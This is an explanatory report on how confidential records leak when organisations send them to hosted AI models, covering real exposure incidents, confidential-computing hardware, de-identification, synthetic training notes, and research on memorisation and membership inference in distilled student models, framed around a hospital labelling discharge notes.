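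Other people could read customers' requests without breaking in. One marketplace sends each request to the cheapest seller of the model, so some sellers set low prices to attract requests and logged them. KIberblick describes private individuals on home internet connections who opened the planted links in a browser and typed in the passwords by hand. Another service was sending part of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers.

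Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. This happened even when the requests went through American companies that resell the lab's models. An automated fetch doesn't prove that a person read the prompt, since a safety filter or a data-collection program could also open links. Automation less easily explains one incident, in which a link appeared in a company chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

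OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosting companies, responded by removing three of those companies and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 of its model connections, some only as a precaution. Dragos concluded that a privacy setting binds only the first company that receives the request.

The experiment doesn't show how likely the hospital's own notes are to be stolen. Dragos has not named the companies, and a hospital would have little reason to buy from an anonymous reseller. But a large American provider opened a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service, so at least part of that request was still stored long after the service had answered it.

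### Shared links and court orders

In mid-2025, people found that search engines were listing private-looking ChatGPT conversations. The users had created a link to share the chat and ticked a box that made it discoverable, probably without realising what this meant. *Fast Company* found about 4,500 of these chats through Google, and OpenAI removed the option within days. In August, *Forbes* reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's share button created a public page without warning users that search engines could list it. Some pages included uploaded documents and spreadsheets. Neither report established that anyone had used the exposed material to harm a particular person.

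In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against the company. It covered personal accounts and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. If the New South Wales worker had deleted the spreadsheet from a personal account that June, OpenAI would still have had to keep the conversation.

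OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to store the chats it had already set aside. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and comes from personal accounts, so it contains nothing from API customers. OpenAI objected that nearly all of the chats were unrelated to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

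The publishers' lawyers and technical experts read the chats under a confidentiality order, and there is no public sign that any of them has misused one. The main risk is probably that some identifying details were not removed. Even the Stanford project's teacher model missed about a tenth of such details in clinical notes.

### What a locally run student would have changed

If each of these organisations had trained a small student model for its task and run it on its own computers, the student would have helped most where the task was narrow and repetitive. Notion, for example, was sorting chats into categories, which a small classifier can often do. With such a classifier, Notion would have had no reason to send every new chat to Fireworks.

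The staff uploads are a different problem because a model that labels notes as urgent or routine can't answer whatever question the Johns Hopkins employee had about a spreadsheet, and it can't stop an employee from opening a public chatbot. The New South Wales agency took more direct steps, such as blocking uploads of personal information to AI tools and limiting manual downloads from its core systems. An approved general-purpose chatbot might also make staff less tempted to use public ones.

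| Case | Who is known to have received or seen the data | Misuse shown | Would a locally run student have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, Loma Linda, New South Wales | An AI company without approval | No | Only if it did the task the employee wanted done |
| Samsung | OpenAI | No | Unlikely, because the tasks were too varied |
| 302.ai | The researchers who found the files | No | Yes for the support chatbot, if its owner secured the logs |
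| DeepSeek database | The researchers who found it | No | Yes for an organisation, but not for members of the public |
| ChatGPT fault, 2023 | Other users | No | Yes |
| Notion and Fireworks | Hackers | No | Yes, except for chats used to train the student |
| Together AI | Whoever downloaded the samples | Yes, a search for passwords | Yes for routine work, except for training records |
| Phala | Possibly a hacker | No | Yes for routine work, except for training records |
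| Dragos experiment | Hackers, resellers and an AI lab | Yes, of planted keys and passwords | Not applicable, because the records were bait |
| Shared chats | Anyone using a search engine | No | Yes, if it had no public share links |
| Orders against OpenAI | Lawyers and experts | No | Yes for OpenAI's copies, but a court can also demand an organisation's own logs |

If the hospital labels 10,000 of its million notes with a hosted teacher and sorts the rest with a local student, it still sends out 1% of the archive as training records, but over a short period. The Phala attacker had access for about 18 days, so a hospital that sent its new discharge notes to that server all year would certainly have exposed 18 days' worth. A one-day labelling job on a random date that year would have had only about a 5% chance of overlapping with the attack, but if it did, the attacker could have read all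 the notes sent that day, possibly the whole 10,000.

Running the student model locally also moves some of the risk to the hospital. 302.ai and DeepSeek made ordinary errors in setting up storage, and a hospital that logs every note its student model processes could do the same.

### Whether a model has repeated one customer's record to another

No publicly documented case appears to prove that a language model learned a record from one customer's submissions and repeated it to another. In the cases above, the data was exposed through storage, software faults, network access or deliberate sharing.

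In January 2023, *Business Insider* reported that an Amazon lawyer had warned staff against giving ChatGPT confidential code after seeing answers that closely resembled the company's internal material. The model had more likely learned from similar public text than from anything Amazon's staff had typed into it, because ChatGPT had then been public for less than two months and its training text came mostly from before 2022.

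Scatter Lab built Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot released in late 2020, from private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps, which analysed their relationships. Users reported that the chatbot produced real people's names, addresses and bank details, and the country's privacy regulator fined the company in 2021. The regulator found that the chatbot chose its replies from a database of about 100 million stored sentences. The exposed details therefore came from stored messages rather than from a model reproducing its training data.

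In its experiment, Dragos planted distinctive text that could prove such a leak, and none of the reported uses of that text involved a model's answer. This is only weak evidence that such leaks don't happen, because Dragos would have noticed one only if the person who received the secret had opened the link or tried the key. A model trained on prompts from July might also not have been released to the public by November, when the experiment ended.

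### Cases that stay hidden

Hospitals and government agencies are heavily overrepresented in the public record because the law requires them to report breaches. US hospitals must notify patients after most breaches of health information, and must also inform the media if a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state. The NSW Reconstruction Authority must keep a public register of certain breaches that are likely to cause serious harm. A manufacturer whose engineer pastes a secret design into a chatbot usually has no such duty, and Samsung's case became known only through the press. The number of hospital cases is therefore not evidence that hospitals are more careless than other organisations.

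Organisations also can't report exposures they haven't noticed. Johns Hopkins found its upload in an internal review, and outsiders discovered the open storage at 302.ai and DeepSeek. The three hosting companies in the Dragos experiment did not know attackers were inside their systems.

Dragos could detect the thefts because trying a stolen key leaves a trace. A hospital has no such signal when someone reads a stolen discharge note, so the absence of visible misuse is little evidence that its notes are safe. It could use the same method by adding a few fictional patients to the 10,000 notes, each with a web link or email address that appears nowhere else. A visit to the link or a message to the address would show that someone had read the note, but a thief who kept the file without using either would go unnoticed.

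## Deciding where the teacher runs and which records it sees

If the hospital labels 10,000 notes with a hosted teacher and sorts the rest with a student, the provider receives 1% of the archive instead of all one million notes. The hospital might also let the student refer notes to the teacher when its confidence is low. If the student referred 2% of the remaining 990,000, this would add 19,800 notes, for a total of 29,800. In general, if the hospital has $N$ notes, labels $n$ of them for training and refers a share $r$ of the rest, then

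$$\text{notes sent} = n + r(N-n)$$

Even this low referral rate exposes almost twice as many notes as the labelling does, and referrals continue for as long as the hospital uses the student on new patients. The student is also most likely to refer unusual cases, because its confidence tends to be low on them, and those patients are probably easier to recognise. If staff handled the difficult notes instead, the number of exposed notes would go back to 10,000.

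Using a student model does not protect the notes the teacher labels to train it, so the hospital still has to decide where the teacher runs and what those notes contain.

### Who can read the notes

The hospital could use a hosted teacher, either under an ordinary contract or on hardware that shields the data from the hosting company. It could also run an open-weight teacher, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines.

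| Where the teacher runs | Who could read a note during labelling | What the hospital relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, under contract | The provider, any intermediary, and anyone who breaks into either | The contract and the provider's security |
| Hosted, on shielded hardware | Nobody outside the shielded machine, if the design works | The chip makers, the software inside the machine and the hospital's own checks |
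| In-house, open-weight | The hospital's own staff and anyone who breaks into its systems | The hospital's own security |

Running an open-weight model on ordinary rented cloud servers is slightly less private than running it in-house, because the cloud company controls the machines and could in principle read their memory.

### Hardware that shields notes from its operator

Encryption usually protects a note in storage and on the network, but the text sits unencrypted in memory while a model processes it, as Kerner explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026). Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by running the model in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine with keys that the operator doesn't have, and a graphics chip (GPU) in a matching mode extends the protection to the model's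 calculations.

The AI developer Cohere offers a service of this kind. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the customer's software first checks an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the code running inside the protected environment. If the code is what the customer expects, the software encrypts the prompt with a key generated inside that environment, and only the code there can decrypt it. Unlike with ordinary TLS, no intermediary can read the prompt in transit. If Cohere's design works, neither its staff nor the cloud company can read the prompt either.

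Cohere lists several remaining risks. An observer can still see the timing and size of messages, so the attack that guesses a topic from packet sizes could work. The chip itself may also leak information through subtle signals such as timing. Physical access is another weakness. SecurityWeek describes an attack in which researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys.

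An attestation also proves only which code is running, so someone still has to check that the code doesn't log or export prompts. Cohere plans to publish its serving software for this purpose, but some of the hardware vendors' low-level software remains closed.

Miller points out in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that Phala, the hosting company where an attacker took over a server, sells only shielded inference. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often such services fail, but it shows that a hospital shouldn't rely on the "shielded" label. An attacker may not need to defeat the chip if the software inside has a flaw, or if an intermediary decrypts the prompt before passing it on. The hospital should at least verify the attestation itself and ask who has audited the code.

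The largest developers are only starting to offer this protection. OpenAI announced on November 25, 2026 that it was testing the protection with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Anthropic has published a design study, the *Confidential Inference Paper*. A hospital that wants shielded hardware today may therefore have to accept a less capable teacher or a smaller provider.

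Speed is a minor concern for a single job of 10,000 notes, where even a 40% loss would hardly matter. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200 chips with well-configured software, and 30–40% with some standard settings. The calculations run at almost full speed, and the delay comes from encrypting the traffic between chips. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

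### What closed models reveal to their provider

In *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations*, Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for running the model in-house. They examined four methods for adapting a closed model, which only its provider can run, to an organisation's private data. Each method puts private examples, or text derived from them, in the model's prompt and uses differential privacy to limit what the answers reveal.

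They identified three points at which data can leak:

- The organisation's private examples can reach the provider while it prepares the prompt.
- Each later query reaches the provider.
- The model's answers can reveal the private examples to whoever sent the query.

In the hospital's plan, these correspond to the 10,000 notes for labelling, the notes it later refers to the teacher, and leakage through the finished student.

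All four methods limit the third leak, but they all reveal queries to the provider, and three also reveal much of the training data. The fourth, DP-OPT, avoids this by using an open model on the organisation's own computers to write the prompt. Hanke and colleagues argue that an organisation with such a model would get better privacy by adapting it directly and not using the provider.

They also compared accuracy and cost on tasks that included deciding whether a short text was positive or negative. GPT-4 Turbo, adapted with one of the four methods, was right 95.9% of the time and cost $138 for 10,000 queries. A local Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was right 96.0% of the time. It cost $27.60 to train and $0.78 to run for 10,000 queries.

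The price gap overstates the advantage of local models in general. The method used with GPT-4 Turbo sent 100 prompts for every query, so an ordinary query would have cost far less. Classifying sentiment is also an easy task, and two scores near 96% don't show how the models would compare on a harder one. The local model was clearly better at summarising conversations, but it was compared with a version of GPT-3 that was already old in 2024. The finding about who receives the data is less dated than the scores, because it follows from how the methods work.

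Unlike the four methods, the hospital's plan trains a separate local model on the teacher's labels. This removes the second leak, except for referred notes. The first leak remains unless the teacher also runs in-house or on shielded hardware.

### How good an in-house teacher can be

Open-weight models have improved a lot since that study. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the most capable ones had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap is wider in some areas. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was six to seven months for computer-security skills in October 2026 and about seven months for a visual reasoning test in September.

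Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models lag by eight to ten months when the test questions are private, but only four to six months when they are public. This may be because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see.

A lag of this size matters less if the task doesn't need the best model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the hosted teacher in the Stanford project, scores 140 on Epoch AI's index. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 141, and the newer Kimi K2.6 scores 152. By this measure, Stanford could now run an equally capable teacher in-house, although a general index may not predict how well a model finds names in clinical notes. Kimi K2.6 would need a server with several expensive GPUs, but in August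 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer GPU were at most a year behind the best models.

Open-weight and locally run models have done well in tests on medical text, but with limits. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested fifteen open-weight models on turning clinical reports into structured data. Without further training, the best results were close to those of expert annotators, as long as the task and instructions were clear. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that several locally run models answered questions about patients accurately but also made some clinically significant errors. The study recommends using them to support clinicians rather than to make decisions alone.

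A small open-weight model can still be a poor teacher. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how well models label the type of bleeding described in head-scan reports. GPT-4o, a hosted model from 2024, had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.850 across four types of bleeding, while Google's open-weight Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, scored 0.667. After they trained Gemma on 2,000 real reports labelled by GPT-4o, it scored 0.845, almost matching GPT-4o.

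The same small model labelled reports poorly on its own but well after distillation. The test had only 100 reports from one institution, and two of the four types appeared in just five or six of them, so the exact scores are uncertain. The student also inherited the teacher's tendency to confuse chronic bleeding with other findings.

Cost is unlikely to decide where the teacher runs. Mansuri and colleagues paid about $0.0024 to label each report with GPT-4o, and they estimate about $0.00016 with their small local student. At those prices, a million reports would cost $2,400 with the hosted model and $160 locally. Discharge notes are often longer than scan reports, so they would probably cost more, and a large in-house teacher would cost more to run than the small student. According to Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, companies are turning to open models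 because they want guaranteed control over their data.

For a narrow task such as sorting notes into "urgent" and "routine", an in-house teacher is probably the best starting point if the hospital has the hardware to run it and the staff to secure it. Staff could label a few hundred notes by hand and compare the teacher's answers with theirs. If the teacher does well enough, no note needs to leave the hospital. Otherwise, the hospital will know roughly how much better a hosted teacher must be.

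### Sending fewer or less sensitive notes

If the hospital uses a hosted teacher, it may need fewer than 10,000 labels. Mansuri and colleagues trained their student on 200 to 2,000 reports. Their fitted trend suggests that a tenfold cut in labelled reports lowers the score by about 0.10. The student scored 0.845 when trained on 2,000 reports and 0.812 when trained on 1,000. The hospital's task has only two labels, so 2,000 notes might be enough. That would reduce the share of the archive exposed through labelling from 1% to 0.2%.

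Labelling 8,000 fewer notes keeps those notes in-house, but the student may then be weaker and refer more notes. If the referral rate rises from 2% to 2.8%, the extra referrals cancel out the benefit. The hospital should therefore choose the sample size and the referral rule together.

Rare cases can also increase the number of records sent to the teacher. Mansuri and colleagues used 500 reports for each type of bleeding, including types uncommon in practice. If the hospital asks the teacher to find such cases, it has to send many more notes than it trains on. A keyword search on the hospital's own computers could find likely candidates first.

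The hospital could also leave out the most sensitive notes, such as those from its HIV and psychiatric clinics. This protects those patients during labelling, but the student then has no examples from those clinics and may do worse on their notes. How much worse depends on the training method. Mansuri and colleagues trained students only on reports that described bleeding, then tested them on 19 reports without any. The student that scored 0.845, which wrote out its answers as text, did not wrongly report bleeding in any of them. A second version, which produced a numerical score for each type of bleeding, did so in 4.

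Referral can undo this protection. If the student has low confidence on notes from the HIV clinic because it never trained on any, it will refer an unusually large share of them to the teacher. The hospital would need a rule that sends notes from excluded clinics to staff instead.

### Removing identifiers

A teacher doesn't need a patient's name to decide whether a note is urgent, so the hospital should remove identifiers before sending anything. Software for this has existed for two decades, but its results vary widely between hospitals and types of note. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of records found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. If 10,000 notes each contained one name, the dictionary-based tools would still miss about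 300 names, and the model would miss about 6,100.

Replacing names with invented ones, instead of blanking them out, makes it harder for a reader to tell which names the software missed. Dates need more care, because a note that asks for a blood test "on 14 March" is urgent only if 14 March is soon. The hospital could shift all the dates in a note by the same random number of days, which would preserve the intervals between them.

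Removing every listed identifier from a patient's notes would still leave the account of what happened to them. *DIRI* (2024) tested whether patients could be identified from what remains, using real notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. After existing tools had masked all the identifiers they could find, a system built on language models still matched 9% of patients to the right entry in a database of several thousand. An attacker would need a similar database. A hacker who had stolen only the notes wouldn't have one, but an insurer or another hospital might.

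*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) considered an attacker who knows a few facts about one person, as a colleague or neighbour might. The study used patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, and had a language model split each description into separate facts. The attacker received three of these facts, reworded, and took the altered description that matched them best as the target's record. The study then estimated how much of the original description could be inferred from that record.

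They also measured how useful the altered text was, by having a small language model answer the exam questions from it.

| Treatment of the description | Attacker finds the right record | Information still inferable | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing identifiers | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o removes details and rephrases | 70% | 67% | 67% |
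| A specialised model finds and generalises personal details | 55% | 45% | 62% |
| GPT-4o repeatedly guesses and removes personal attributes | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| Description left out entirely | Not applicable | Not applicable | 44% |

After the commercial tool had removed identifiers, the attacker still found the right record 79% of the time. This result is more relevant here than the widely quoted one, that 74% of the information could still be inferred, compared with 85% with no protection. Much of the information that remained was medical content, such as symptoms and test results, which a teacher would need to label the note, so a score near zero would be the wrong goal.

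Stronger methods reduced this to about 55%, but they also lowered accuracy on the exam questions. Having the description raised the share of correct answers from 44% to 69%. The Azure tool reduced this 25-point gain by 2 points, and the two strongest methods reduced it by 7. The loss could be smaller for the hospital, because choosing between "urgent" and "routine" may require less detail than answering an exam question. However, the hospital's real notes are longer than the exam descriptions and probably contain more facts that an acquaintance would recognise.

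Two of these methods used GPT-4o, so a hospital that copied them exactly would send the full notes to a provider before any details were removed. To avoid this, it would have to use a local model for this step. Language models can also remove or distort medical facts along with the identifiers, a problem that *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) sets out to measure.

Removing identifiers is still worthwhile because it reduces accuracy only slightly and protects patients from a casual reader, such as a reviewer at the provider. Mansuri and colleagues removed identifiers from their reports before labelling, and their student still matched its teacher. Removing identifiers gives much weaker protection against someone who is looking for a particular patient.

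### Inventing the training notes

The hospital could avoid sending real notes by asking the teacher to invent some. A prompt might ask for the discharge note of an older man with heart failure who needs a follow-up visit within two days, and the hospital would already know the correct label is "urgent". The provider would learn how the hospital defines urgency but nothing about any real patient.

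Tang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Does Synthetic Data Generation of LLMs Help Clinical Text Mining?*, tested an early version of this idea. They had ChatGPT write thousands of labelled sentences, trained small models on them, and compared these with models trained on real text. The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the task. For finding the names of diseases and chemicals, the average F1 was 64.0% with synthetic sentences and 86.1% with real ones. For deciding whether a sentence described a link between two things, such as a gene and a disease, it was 83.7% with synthetic sentences and 85.9% with real ones.

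The real text came from research abstracts, not clinical notes, though these results are often cited in discussions of patient records. The method still used some real data. For the first task, each prompt included a disease or chemical name from the real training set, and for the second, each included six real examples. Without examples, ChatGPT tended to repeat itself, and the trained models did much worse.

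A better teacher hasn't clearly solved the problem. Mansuri and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 invented scan reports and trained Gemma on those instead of real ones. The two students scored 0.645 and 0.635, slightly below Gemma without further training. They report that no student trained on invented reports beat that baseline at any sample size, although one scored 0.735 in a supplementary check, which was still below the best student trained on real reports.

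Each prompt also included three real reports, drawn from a pool of 300, as examples for GPT-4o to imitate. The method therefore exposed at most 300 real reports instead of 2,000, but each appeared in about 20 prompts on average. The method also cost about $33, compared with $5 for labelling the real reports.

Lack of variety is a likely reason for the poor results. *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that language models often fail to reproduce the diversity and nuance of real clinical text. Real discharge notes contain abbreviations, contradictions and half-finished sentences, and a student trained only on tidy notes may struggle with them. Mansuri and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but couldn't confirm it because their test had so few rare cases.

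The hospital's task resembles the one on which Tang and colleagues lost only about two points, since both require a single judgement about a text. But labelling a scan report also requires judgement, and invented reports failed on that task. The hospital could run a small test of whether invented notes work for its own task by training a student on them and testing it on a few hundred real notes that its staff had labelled. If the student did well, the hospital would have kept every patient's records from the provider.

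Showing the teacher some real notes as examples would probably improve the results but would expose those patients' information. If an in-house model wrote the invented notes instead, the examples would never leave the hospital. However, a model that can write good notes with the right labels may also be able to label the real notes directly.

Another approach is to train a model on the confidential records and have it produce artificial ones, but these can still reveal the originals. When Xin and colleagues did this with the exam descriptions, 48% of the information could still be inferred, and the share of correct answers fell from 69% to 61%. Adding a formal privacy guarantee to the training reduced the leakage but made the text much less useful.

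### Rules on sending data and using the labels

The hospital could have the teacher label records from a research collection instead of its own notes, but research collections also have rules. To get MIMIC, a widely used set of de-identified US hospital records, from the data repository PhysioNet, researchers must complete training and promise in a signed agreement not to share access with anyone else.

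PhysioNet has become stricter about hosted models. Its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) stated that the agreement prohibits sending the data through APIs from companies such as OpenAI, but suggested alternatives, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review turned off.

The current notice, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), no longer recommends any service and strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must make sure that it doesn't keep the data, train on it or allow humans to review it. PhysioNet warns that even a service advertised as zero-retention may keep data through internal logging or caching, and tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they can't fully verify. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* confirms that researchers can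 use local models without restriction.

The 2025 notice is somewhat contradictory because it repeats that the agreement prohibits sending data through APIs, then sets conditions for doing so. A cautious researcher would treat those conditions as a minimum. Given the retention and caching rules described earlier, the conditions seem to rule out Anthropic's most capable models on default terms, and perhaps any service with a day-long prompt cache.

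These rules don't cover the hospital's own notes. But PhysioNet imposes them on de-identified records, so a hospital has at least as much reason to apply them to notes that still contain names.

The hospital also needs permission to use the labels. Some providers' terms restrict customers from training other models on their models' outputs. The wording of the restriction determines whether it covers a small model that sorts discharge notes. Open-weight models can also come with licence conditions. The hospital should settle this before it sends the first note, or it could expose 10,000 patients' records for labels it isn't allowed to use.

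## Training the student on the confidential records

If the hospital trains the student on its 10,000 labelled notes, distillation can protect patients only by reducing how much of each note the student retains. A distilled student repeats much less of its training text word for word than a model of the same size trained on the same records without a teacher, but an attacker can still identify some of the student's training records.

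### How much training text a student repeats

Borkar and colleagues made this comparison on a million 256-token passages of public web text. They first trained a teacher, a 12-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, on the passages. They then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same passages. One copy, the student, learned to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 2. The other learned to predict each actual next token in the text. Both copies went through the data four times.

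By their test of continuing a 50-token prompt exactly for 50 tokens, the teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the directly trained model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. In absolute numbers, the student could repeat 706 passages and the directly trained model about 1,700. The result held for other models and other text:

| Models and training text | Teacher | Trained directly | Distilled student |
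|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web pages | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia articles | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, synthetic text | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2, web pages | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, web pages | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The result also holds under two other definitions of memorisation. When Borkar and colleagues counted near matches instead of exact ones, the directly trained Pythia model had 1,104 and the student had 502. When they required 100 matching tokens after a 100-token prompt, the counts were 630 and 316.

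The student predicted unseen text slightly better than the directly trained model, so learning less does not explain why it memorised less. Borkar and colleagues state that the student gained 78% of the teacher's advantage on unseen text. That matches their results for OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, but their Pythia results imply only about 19%.

Most of what the student memorised was easy to memorise. Both the teacher and the directly trained model had also memorised 676 of the student's 706 memorised passages, which tended to be repetitive and predictable. The teacher had memorised another 1,955 passages that the directly trained model had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them (0.9%). Passages inherited in this way made up 2.5% of what the Pythia student memorised from web pages, compared with 13% for the OLMo-2 student and 27% for the Qwen-3 student.

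A student can inherit memorised records from its teacher only if the teacher trained on them, as it had in Borkar and colleagues' tests. A hosted teacher that has never trained on the hospital's notes has no memorised notes to pass on. A hospital that trained its own large model on the archive and then distilled it on the same notes would match the tested case.

### Why matching a teacher reduces memorisation

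Suppose a note ends "return to clinic on Thursday", and nothing earlier in the note indicates the day. Direct training keeps pushing the model's probability for "Thursday" towards 100%, which the model can reach only by memorising the note. If a teacher gives "Thursday" a probability of 25%, a student trained by soft distillation has its lowest loss when it also gives 25%, so memorising the day would not lower its loss.

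Borkar and colleagues call the first outcome forced memorisation. Their evidence comes from 696 passages that the teacher and the directly trained model had memorised but the student had not. The teacher's predictions were confident throughout these passages. The directly trained model gave the correct text a high probability, but its probabilities were more spread out than the teacher's. The researchers interpret this combination as overfitting to text that the small model could not really predict. The student's predictions were also uncertain, but it gave the correct text a low probability and so did not reproduce it.

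This account is plausible but probably incomplete. The teacher had memorised all 696 passages, so its probabilities for the correct tokens were presumably close to 100%, and matching them should be much like training on the text itself. The temperature of 2 may explain part of the difference, because it turns a choice between two tokens at 99% and 1% into roughly 91% and 9%, which trains the student to make less confident predictions. But soft probabilities can't be the whole explanation, because hard distillation reduced memorisation by the same amount.

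### Hard distillation and small training sets

To test hard distillation, Borkar and colleagues gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it write the remaining 206, and trained a new student on the result. This student also memorised 0.07% of the original passages. A low rate is to be expected, because the student saw a passage's original continuation only if the teacher had reproduced it. The hospital would not get this benefit by labelling its notes, because the student would still train on the original notes. The test also couldn't detect memorisation of the first 50 tokens, which were original text, because it used them as the prompt.

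The hard-distilled student inherited 50 passages that the teacher had memorised and the directly trained model had not, compared with 18 for the soft-distilled student. When a teacher generates a memorised passage, the student trains on it like any other text. Both numbers are small next to 1,955, so using distillation at all mattered much more here than whether it was soft or hard.

Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, found much higher rates with a smaller training set. Singh trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on 10,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then distilled it into smaller GPT-2 models. An answer counted as memorised if the model reproduced it exactly when given the instruction.

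| Training method | Student with 760 million parameters | Student with 120 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly | 52.3% | 33.0% |
| Soft distillation | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Hard distillation | 31.5% | 12.9% |
| Reverse KL distillation | 9.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are hundreds of times higher than those for web pages. A likely reason is that a model can learn 10,000 examples far more thoroughly than a million. The hospital also plans to use 10,000 records, so Singh's rates may be more relevant than the web-page rates if its student generates text.

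Soft distillation barely helped the larger student, which was half the size of its teacher. Singh describes a version of soft distillation that also trains on the original answers, which would weaken its effect. Hard distillation worked better than soft for this student, so it isn't clear that soft distillation is generally safer.

Reverse KL distillation had the lowest rates. It swaps the teacher and the student in the KL formula, so the loss mainly penalises the student for producing text to which the teacher assigns low probability. On new instructions, the larger student also scored higher than its directly trained counterpart on all three measures of text overlap with the reference answers. The smaller student scored higher on two measures and lower on the third. Singh used only one dataset and warns that distillation does not guarantee complete privacy, so this method is worth testing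 on the hospital's own notes but isn't yet a proven defence.

### Temperature and removing risky passages

Borkar and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced how much their student memorised. But Jagielski and colleagues tested membership inference on the records used to train an image-recognition teacher, and found that a higher temperature made the attack slightly easier. A hospital therefore cannot rely on raising the temperature to improve privacy in general.

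Removing the passages that a student memorises is more promising. Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that their first student had memorised and distilled a new student on the rest. The new student memorised only four passages, none of which the first had memorised. The hospital could likewise train a trial student, keep it private, and remove the notes that student repeats before training the one it will use.

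They also tried to predict which passages a student would memorise. Their simplest predictor used how far a standard compression program could shrink the passage and how well the teacher predicted it, both of which can be measured without a student. In a test with three non-memorised passages for every memorised one, it flagged every memorised passage, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged were memorised.

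Memorised passages are much rarer in real data. At the same rate of false alarms, the predictor would flag about 2,700 of the million passages to catch the 706, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. Discarding 0.3% of the data would still be a small loss. However, the removal experiment removed the 706 passages that a student had memorised, so it did not test removing the passages that the predictor flags. Training the predictor also required knowing which passages a finished student had memorised, so a hospital would probably have to train a trial student before building its own predictor.

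The results for one model may not apply to another. When Borkar and colleagues trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same passages, the three families memorised completely different ones. If the hospital switched its student to another family, it would have to repeat the check.

### Why membership can still be detected

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether distillation hides the records in the transfer set, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The attacker trained reference models and tried to tell whether a given photograph was in the student's training data. The attack worked best when the attacker had the exact teacher, so a hospital that uses a well-known model as its teacher would make the attack easier. It worked less well when the attacker had to build a substitute teacher from similar data, but it still identified up to 1% of the photographs in the training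 data at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times as many as guessing would.

They also tested self-distillation, in which the teacher and student train on the same records. They varied how much the student learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than the original labels. The attack worked slightly better when the student relied more on the teacher, probably because the student was relearning what the teacher had memorised. They concluded that distillation should not be seen as making the student's training data more private.

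This is compatible with the sharp fall in memorised web passages, because extraction and membership inference measure different things. The extraction test counts a passage only if the student gets all 50 tokens right. A student with a 95% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, would do this only about 8% of the time. A membership attack can combine weak evidence from every token, and needs only a detectable difference between a student trained with the record and one trained without it. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* found a similar difference for teachers' training data. Membership was easiest to infer for tasks such as creative writing, while text was easiest to extract for classification and for questions answered from a given passage.

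The Pythia student memorised 58% fewer passages than a model trained directly on them, but it could still repeat 706. A student that had never seen the passages, or anything derived from them, would probably repeat almost none, apart from highly predictable text. The self-distillation test suggests that distillation may not reduce membership leakage even compared with direct training, although that test used images and small networks.

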